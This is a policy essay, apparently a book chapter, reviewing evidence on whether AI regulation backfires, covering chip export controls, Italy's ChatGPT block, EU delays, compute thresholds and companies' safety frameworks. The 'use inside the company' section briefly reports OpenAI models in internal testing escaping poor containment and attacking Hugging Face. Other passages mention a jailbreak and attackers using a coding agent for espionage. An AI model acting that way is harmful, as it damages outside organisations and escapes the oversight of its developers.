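An older experiment tested how businesspeople react to the prospect of AI rules, but it only asked about their plans. For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), Lee, Larsen and colleagues surveyed 1,245 American managers in health care, transport and retail in August 2019. Each manager read a short text chosen at random. One group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies disclose how they built their AI systems and what effects those systems had. Others read about their industry's regulator, a California privacy law, or the existing laws on negligence and discrimination that already applied to AI. A comparison group read about AI with no mention of regulation.

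On average, managers planned to use AI in 3.4 business processes the following year. Reading about the bill lowered that number by about 0.55, or 16 percent, while reading about their own industry's regulator had no significant effect. A reminder of existing law reduced planned adoption at least as much as the bill did, even though the managers' legal position hadn't changed. So the survey partly measured how managers react to being reminded of the law, which may differ from how they would react to a new rule.

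The fall in planned adoption came mainly from firms with less than $10 million in revenue. Most of them would probably have been exempt, because the bill covered companies with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal data on more than a million consumers. Large firms seemed better able to bear the cost, which would support the worry about concentration, but the small firms' managers may have been reacting to a burden they would never have faced.

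The survey provides little evidence about spending on ethics. Managers divided an AI budget among six categories, none of which was ethics. Managers who read about the bill allocated three percentage points more to developing AI strategy, which took about 15 percent of the average budget, and less to training staff and buying AI software. The later journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), describes this as spending on strategy "including ethical issues", but the survey question asked only about AI strategy that fitted the company's overall business strategy.

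The managers also rated the importance of various ethical issues. All four groups that read about regulation or existing law rated safety as more important than the comparison group did. That answer is easy to give in a seven-minute survey, and Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that it measured intentions, not behaviour. The managers were also asked about using AI, while the backfire argument is mostly about building it. A hospital that adopts less AI may avoid some errors or miss a tool that would have prevented others, so the 16 percent fall doesn't show whether total harm would increase or decrease.

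### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks over the next five years, rating severity only for risks within their expertise.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. It tied for first in severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6 percent if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Yet when the whole panel chose the risks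 that worried them most, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five.

The experts also considered a scenario in which companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce AI risks. Their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to about 7 percent in this scenario, one of the largest drops for any risk. This doesn't settle whether regulation backfires, because describing the measures as cost-effective largely assumes that they work. The scenario also didn't specify a rule, so the experts may have imagined different ones, such as compulsory audits or an international treaty.

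The experts expected the same measures to reduce the danger from centralised power, not increase it, but the expected drop was smaller, from 18 to 11 percent. Critics who fear that rules meant to calm a race will leave AI in a few hands may find that difference significant.

For most risks, the panel rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly responsible, along with developers of general-purpose AI. These ratings do not necessarily show confidence in regulators, because the survey's definition of responsibility combined how far somebody ought to act, how capable they were of acting, and how much they contributed to the harm. An expert who thought governments were making AI more dangerous could also have given them a high rating.

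### Forecasting the effect of a delay

Forecasters have also tried to estimate how much time a slowdown would gain. Anthropic gave them a test case at the end of November 2026, when it disclosed that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was voluntary, but a law could require something similar.

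The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who presents the forecast in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research.

A limit on how companies use their models appears to gain more time. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If companies observed the 14-day wait throughout AI's takeoff, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait would delay the automation of AI research by about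 two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar figures for superintelligence, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result isn't independent confirmation, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

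If these forecasts are right, a law that merely postponed one training run would have little benefit to offset any displacement it caused. But days of delay don't measure risk, because a company could use six weeks to fix a serious security flaw, making its next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time. Nobody can check the two-to-three-day figure directly, because that would require seeing what would have happened without the delay. The model's dated predictions about AI progress are easier to test.

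The forecasters want a much larger slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. But he accepts part of the case against acting alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

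## Evasion and relocation under existing AI rules

Lifland and the other forecasters had to guess how companies would behave under rules that don't exist yet. But some AI rules have been in force long enough for people to evade them, move away from them or stay below their thresholds. To judge whether one of these rules backfired, we need to know what moved, how much, whether the rule caused it and whether total harm rose. Researchers know the least about harm because they have mostly counted chips, users and code.

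### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The block lasted four weeks and is the best natural experiment so far, because Italian programmers lost the chatbot overnight while similar programmers in neighbouring countries kept it. GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, has a timestamped record of both groups' work.

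*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported within weeks that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases of finished software, which are rare. The chance that a developer released something on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4 percent. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of output showed no significant change.

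A later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this result. It covered more than 36,000 users and found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something over the first two business days, perhaps because the ChatGPT of 2023 had been giving them code with errors they couldn't recognise.

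Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite. They compared Italy with France and Portugal over sixteen weeks, and estimated that productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the block and by 15 percent among novices. Their longer window doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since they found a fall in the first week too. The two teams also used different output measures, definitions of novices and comparison countries.

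Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for evasion. On the first working day of the block, an index of Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the first week, the number of Italians who reached the anonymity network Tor through its unlisted entry points rose by about 9 percent. Both increases are relative to other EU countries, so the block very probably caused them. But neither measures the share of ChatGPT's Italian users who got round the block.

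Bonabi and colleagues concluded that evasion was too small to affect their results, which hardly change when they use only data from the first week, before most people would have set up a VPN. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, which weakens this check.

The authority was trying to protect personal data. Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN gave OpenAI much the same data as before, while those who stopped using it gave none. In the break-even calculation, this kind of evasion has a *k* of about 1, so it weakens the rule but can't make it backfire unless the VPN services themselves misused people's data. OpenAI also had to respond to the authority's privacy concerns before the block ended. The Italian case therefore shows that people quickly evade a sudden ban, and possibly that the ban reduces their output, but it doesn't show an increase in harm. It is also a poor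 guide to bans on development, because a frontier developer needs a data centre to evade a rule, not just a laptop like a chatbot user.

### Redesigned, smuggled and rented chips

American controls on chip exports to China began in October 2022. Nvidia first got around them legally by launching the A800 and H800, which are basically the same as the banned A100 and H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). After the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia sold China the H20, which complied with the new limits, until the department required a licence for that chip too in April 2025.

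Smuggling grew alongside these redesigns. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to allow for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

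Both numbers depend on guesses. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the documented total, and one of them involves chips that seem to be missing from a company's data centres in Malaysia. The researchers assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also borrowed from the CNAS model. Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

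Enforcement has been slow. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business over an alleged $300 million of diverted equipment. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that would report their own location, notes that investigators in such cases work from shipping and payment records months or years later. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the twelve months to May, $252 million of it for chipmaking equipment rather than chips. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips that universities and research institutes had probably acquired directly.

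The controls caused the smuggling, because buyers could otherwise have bought the chips legally. It is much less clear how much of the lost legal trade smuggling replaced. China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20 chips between their launch in 2024 and the new licence requirement in April 2025. Over the next three months, smugglers sold about 44,000 H100-equivalents of banned chips, according to Epoch AI's conversion of figures from a Financial Times report. That roughly matches the average quarterly imports of H20s before the requirement. But smugglers were already selling banned chips before April, so only part of this trade replaced the H20s.

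Some Chinese engineers have taken their work to chips abroad instead of bringing the chips to China. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the finished models home. Renting computing power abroad is generally legal for Chinese companies, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. To stop it, regulators would have to monitor how customers use chips over time as well as where the chips go. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) predicts that this change would bring difficult trade-offs.

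Smuggling on this scale is substantial displacement, but it doesn't fit the usual picture of underground development. Reselling the chips isn't illegal in China, so the trade is hidden more from American officials than from Chinese ones. Without the controls, the same buyers could have bought more chips openly. Smuggling would raise total harm only if the chips went to more dangerous users than legal sales would have reached, and the estimates don't cover who used them.

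### Whether the controls sped China up

A stronger version of the backfire argument is that the controls made Chinese AI better. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the shortage of chips may have forced Chinese companies to build cheaper and more self-sufficient systems, which they then gave away. They point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of escalating restrictions. Abiri reports that the performance gap fell from 9 to 2 percent over one thirteen-month period.

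DeepSeek is the best example in support of this view. Its technical report on the V3 model, from December 2024, describes training on H800 chips and elaborate work to make communication between them more efficient. Nvidia had slowed that communication in the H800 to satisfy the export rules.

DeepSeek's efficiency has other explanations, including the chips and engineering skills it already had. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, had acquired more than 10,000 A100 chips by mid-2022, before the controls began. High-Flyer had also long focused on data-centre engineering, because tiny delays cost a trading firm money.

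Chinese developers also learn from American ones. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's first reasoning model showed in September 2024 that a new approach worked, and how DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both methods would exist without chip controls, but a chip shortage makes them more attractive.

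There is better evidence that the controls have slowed China's production of AI hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, attributes Huawei's difficulties to restrictions on the equipment its chip manufacturer needs. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

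Chinese companies switched to domestic chips. After the H20 restrictions, Huawei passed Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI estimates. But when the United States later approved sales of the more advanced H200, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it, and the Institute for Security and Technology sees no sign that the approval has changed China's push for its own chips. Either the controls started a shift that Washington can't reverse, or China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. A 2015 industrial plan had already set that goal, which favours the second explanation, though the controls must have added urgency.

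Chip export controls can slow Chinese developers even if they also prompt efficiency gains, because better methods only partly make up for missing chips. A narrowing gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show that the controls failed to slow China, since the gap might have closed sooner with unlimited chips. The controls backfired if they led to methods that would otherwise have appeared much later, and if those methods helped dangerous developers more than the shortage held them back. Comparing the efficiency gains of Chinese developers with those of American developers, who had no such shortage, would be a first test of whether the controls sped up the discovery of these methods.

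### A control on the models themselves

In June 2026 the American government was easing its chip controls, which *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) criticised as giving up long-term advantage for short-term stability. That month the government also began to restrict models, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody (Fortune, 2026).

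The government didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The order seems to have been a response to a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic replied it had seen no evidence of a broad jailbreak. Fable 5 became available abroad again on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

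Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order drove customers to foreign competitors. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on a Chinese one. Large models take much longer than two days to train, so the order could have influenced only the timing and marketing of these releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't report how many customers switched or how many came back in July. A company that routes requests to many models could supply those counts, which would make this episode a worldwide version of the Italian experiment.

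If customers did switch to open-weight models, it isn't obvious whether risk rose. A British and an American government institute tested the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
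| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated break-in | 17 | 28.5 |
| Break-ins completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was a weaker attacker than the closed models, but its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had disabled some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table doesn't compare the products that customers get. An attacker who switched from a closed model to Kimi K3 would have a less capable model with fewer restrictions. Whether that helped the attacker would depend on how well the closed model's safeguards had been working.

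The order, which was meant to improve security, had another possible drawback. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so part of the company's own staff could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks, until a second letter exempted them for that model on 26 June. They presumably included some people who work on its safeguards.

### Late releases in Europe

Europe's rules have mostly delayed products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023, and Anthropic first released Claude the same month. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, so Europeans waited about four months for Bard and fourteen for Claude.

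These delays began before the EU AI Act, which is often blamed for them, came into force in August 2024. Google postponed Bard's EU launch after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information about privacy. Bard had already launched in Britain in March 2023, under a nearly identical data protection law. The difference therefore came less from the law's text than from how the Irish regulator used it.

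Later cases have mixed causes too. In 2024 Meta declined to release in the EU the versions of its Llama model that can interpret images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple postponed AI features there and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Companies that blame regulation are also lobbying against it, and they stagger launches for commercial reasons as well. Comparing their delays in the EU with their delays in similar countries outside it would help show how much regulation contributes.

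In these cases only the release date changed, and development continued elsewhere as before. Europeans may have been safer because they received products that others had already tested, or less safe because they lacked tools that their attackers had. Woodward and Rogoyski expect access to the best models to become part of national cyber defence, though they add that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. On that view, a few months without a chatbot in 2023 did little harm, but a similar delay could matter more for the models of 2026.

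### Training below the threshold

A rule can also become less effective without any developer relocating or concealing its work. California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one the Biden administration chose in January 2025 for its short-lived export controls on model weights. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less compute than this. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders probably overestimated how many models exceeded the threshold.

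This isn't in itself evidence of evasion, because computation is expensive and developers would look for algorithms that get more capability from it with or without a law. Evasion should produce many models just below the threshold and few just above it. Nvidia's export chips fit that pattern, because the company took products that exceeded the limit and changed the features that the rule measured. Kaplan's statement doesn't give the total training computation for each model, so nobody can use it to check whether the Claude models cluster just below the threshold.

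A threshold that misses the most capable models reduces *r*, the safety that a rule adds, and leaves *q* at zero. This makes the rule less useful but not harmful, though it could do harm if people assumed that models below the threshold were safe. Legislators can also fix a threshold more easily than they can bring back a company that has left. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. A threshold based on tested capabilities or on a company's spending would depend less on training methods.

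### Use inside the company

The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing at OpenAI, with reduced safeguards and in what the company believed was an isolated environment. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the attack on poor containment, and argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models. They cite an expert's comment that existing AI regulation doesn't cover developers' internal use of their models.

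Existing AI laws mostly apply to models released to the public, not to those used only inside a company. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. China requires a security assessment and a filing for public-facing services, but not for models that stay inside the company. Developers had filed more than 700 models there by the end of 2025. California is a partial exception because its law requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The June order to Anthropic also applied inside the company, because it restricted who could use the models instead of where they were sold.

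The gap counts as displacement only if the rules cause companies to keep models internal for longer. Developers have strong reasons to do this even without a law, such as speeding up their own research. The time between the end of training and public release would be a good measure, if companies disclosed it. If that time increased after a release-based rule took effect, especially for models the rule covered, it would suggest that the rule was partly responsible.

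This is still one of the more plausible ways an existing kind of rule could backfire. An unreleased model can be the most capable one in the world, and outsiders can't test it. In Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model, a longer delay before deployment also makes restraint harder to sustain. Legislators could remove the incentive to delay release by making the duty begin when training ends or when staff start to use the model.

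### Chinese models in American firms

The spread of Chinese open-weight models is a useful test of how easily people attribute a change to regulation. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many different models, these models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, with roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models. The 61 percent figure counts only the most popular models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2 percent figure. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch between models, and the figures exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

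American companies have also adopted Chinese open-weight AI models. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the adopters (covered in The Record, "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen"). The chairs consider the trend a security risk, but they say companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well.

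Regulation explains little of this directly. Apart from the shutdown in June, no rule stopped American companies from buying American models, and Chinese models had begun to gain ground well before then. Chip controls may have had an indirect effect if they made Chinese models cheaper, but that depends on the disputed claim about DeepSeek and its competitors. Regulation is a more plausible explanation for the choices of foreign governments. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose national models now build on Alibaba's Qwen, and a government that fears losing access overnight has a reason to prefer a model it can run itself.

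A better test would compare companies that a rule affects with similar companies that it doesn't. For example, if a state's rule made American models more expensive to use, and companies there switched to Chinese models faster than similar companies in a neighboring state, the rule would be the likely cause.

Whatever drives the trend, it reduces oversight of how people use AI. Anthropic discovered a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in September 2025 because the attackers were using its coding agent, which runs on a service the company can monitor. If they had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, no developer could have monitored them or cut off their access. But attackers can already do that, so ordinary American businesses like Airbnb and DoorDash add little to this danger by adopting Chinese models.

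## Market concentration and safety practice under existing AI rules

Even if a rule drives no one away, it can also do harm by leaving fewer companies in control of AI or by leading the companies that obey it to do less for safety. Two sets of rules have been in force long enough to look for these effects. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. California's disclosure law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

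### How concentrated AI is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Four firms with 25 percent each give 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

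Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports the index for each layer of the AI supply chain as of July 2026:

| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models, by usage | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1 |
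| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

AI laws mostly cover models, which are the least concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. The most concentrated layers are in chipmaking, where one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced designs. AI safety rules don't regulate that business, so they can't have caused ASML's monopoly.

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, whose customers switch between models more readily than most, so it may make the market look more competitive than it is. Akimitsu also gives an index based on how many frontier models each developer released, which stayed near 500 from 2022 to 2026, the level that about 20 developers with equal shares would produce. If the EU's duties or SB 53 had driven many developers out of the market, the index should have risen.

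However, the test is weak. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, all from before the EU could enforce its rules. The sample is also broad, with 164 models for 2025, so it could miss the loss of a few competitors at the top, where concentration matters most for safety.

Concentration by country has increased. The index for the nationality of frontier developers rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, as the United States and China widened their lead over other countries. These figures don't establish that European regulation caused Europe's small share. The rise began before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, and a national total can't separate the effect of a law from the effect of having less money and fewer data centres.

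### The cost of computation

Economies of scale in computing power, data and talent are another likely cause of concentration. Akimitsu cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who found that these economies push the market for large models towards a few firms. Akimitsu also cites an estimate that the computation used in training has doubled about every six months over the deep-learning era, or quadrupled each year. Even if computation keeps getting cheaper at its pre-2021 pace, the cost of such training roughly triples each year.

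Compliance costs are small by comparison. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system meet the requirements, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it verified. Together, these costs are 5 to 9 percent of the €170,000 that the Commission assumed such a system would cost. The study behind the proposal estimated that a company without a quality management system would also need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

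That last cost is about the same for a large company as for a small one, so it supports the worry about concentration among firms that build hospital or recruitment software. But few of these firms have had to pay it yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. The estimates are also of little use for judging the effect on frontier developers, whose duties are different.

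### Who is exempt

SB 53 applies in full only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that reaches the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold publishes a simpler report, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, though it must still report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. California's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the full law covers.

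With these exemptions, the state laws can't do much to keep small developers out of the market. They could discourage a company from growing past the threshold, but a company close to $500 million in revenue would give up far more by staying below it than it would spend on a safety framework.

The EU has no revenue test for general-purpose models. It adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ operations of training computation, but smaller developers must still document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Some of them published summaries before the largest companies did. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but did find them from the Swiss AI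 Initiative, the Polish open project SpeakLeash, Hugging Face and Bria AI.

### What companies lobbied for

Large AI companies have mostly asked for weaker rules. If they were using regulation to shut out rivals, they should be asking for strict rules that reach small firms. Meta lobbied against an earlier and tougher Californian bill, SB 1047, and opposed the RAISE Act through several industry groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Meta also wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

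Industry lobbying also weakened SB 53, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares bills across states up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

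This looks like regulatory capture, but not the kind that critics of licensing predict, because companies that persuade legislators to require only what they already do gain no protection from competitors. Their influence keeps *r* small in the break-even calculation, so less displacement is needed for the law to backfire.

OpenAI's recent lobbying fits the critics' prediction better. It campaigned against SB 53 in 2025, warning Governor Gavin Newsom that "early-stage teams" often couldn't absorb compliance costs. In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to make the law stricter by requiring companies to monitor new models during training and testing and to meet higher cybersecurity standards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control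 company, who thinks such rules could become a "moat" around established developers.

OpenAI had already started paying for safeguards of this kind, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would make its competitors pay as well. But as long as the revenue threshold stayed at $500 million, those competitors would be other large companies. Kimura himself accepts that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI also had reason to appear responsible after the attack, so we can't tell from its request which motive mattered most.

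Capture can also work through careers, as Karpf predicted for evaluators embedded in AI companies. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, one author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and another, Michael Chen, joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, is at OpenAI. These are moves by policy experts, not regulators. They show how small the pool of experts is, but not that anyone changed their advice to get a job.

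### Safety plans before and after the laws

SB 53 made frontier safety policies compulsory, which leading developers had already begun publishing in September 2023. These policies explain how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The quality varied. That month the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave C+ to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ to those of xAI and Meta, and F to DeepSeek and Alibaba.

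The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws had some influence. They were also building more dangerous models, which may have been another reason for the change.

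Some AI companies now keep their legally required safety framework separate from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to TensorFeed, OpenAI made the same split in May 2026. Keeping two documents lets a company promise more in the voluntary one than it would risk in the legal one, and withdraw those promises without breaking the law.

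SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks or face fines, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. A dispute arose almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The allegation came from outside the government, which is how Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted enforcement would work. The law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

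### Promises that disappear

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the best test so far of whether disclosure laws lead companies to make their safety plans vaguer. Zhu collected the public versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers, seven of which had published more than one version, and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. For each important change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

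The answer was no for 64 percent of the changes, or 30 percent on a looser standard that gives credit for mentioning the general type of commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x". A later version dropped the number, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

Companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere about 75 percent of the existing commitments they changed. They disclosed these changes less often than improvements. The 75 percent figure excludes 173 new commitments. When those are included, new and strengthened commitments slightly outnumber weakened ones.

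Zhu also compares revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect:

| | Before January 2026 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes a reader could not identify from the company's account | 60% | 67% |
| Weakened, as a share of existing commitments that changed | 78% | 72% |
| Weakened, as a share of all changes including new commitments | 57% | 41% |

The last row is calculated from Zhu's counts. Much of its improvement comes from Meta, which added 57 commitments in one revision. Without Meta, the later figure is 52 percent. So the frameworks don't show companies rushing to weaken their promises once the law applied, but they also don't show a clear improvement in how openly companies reported changes.

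Six revisions before SB 53 and six after are too few to establish the law's effect, and only three of the earlier ones came with a company account of the changes. The comparison also includes voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which SB 53 may not cover. Anthropic's largest revision of that policy, made after the law took effect, contained 86 important changes, and a reader couldn't have identified 58 of them from the company's account. Zhu coded the changes with the help of Anthropic's Claude models, and no second person independently checked the coding.

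SB 53 requires a company to justify any "material modification" within 30 days, but it doesn't define the term or require a list of what changed. xAI published no account of a revision it made between December 2025 and June 2026. Zhu counted 44 important changes in that revision, 24 of them weakenings. He proposes that the law require companies to list each change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most revisions, so listing changes can't be very burdensome.

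A company can weaken a promise without doing less safety work. It might drop a test because it has found a better one, or keep running the test without promising to. None of this evidence shows a company cutting its safety work because it had met a legal requirement, as the safety-floor model by Laufer and colleagues predicts for some weak rules. Evidence of such cuts would have to come from safety budgets and staff records, which the laws don't require companies to publish.

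### Box-ticking in Europe

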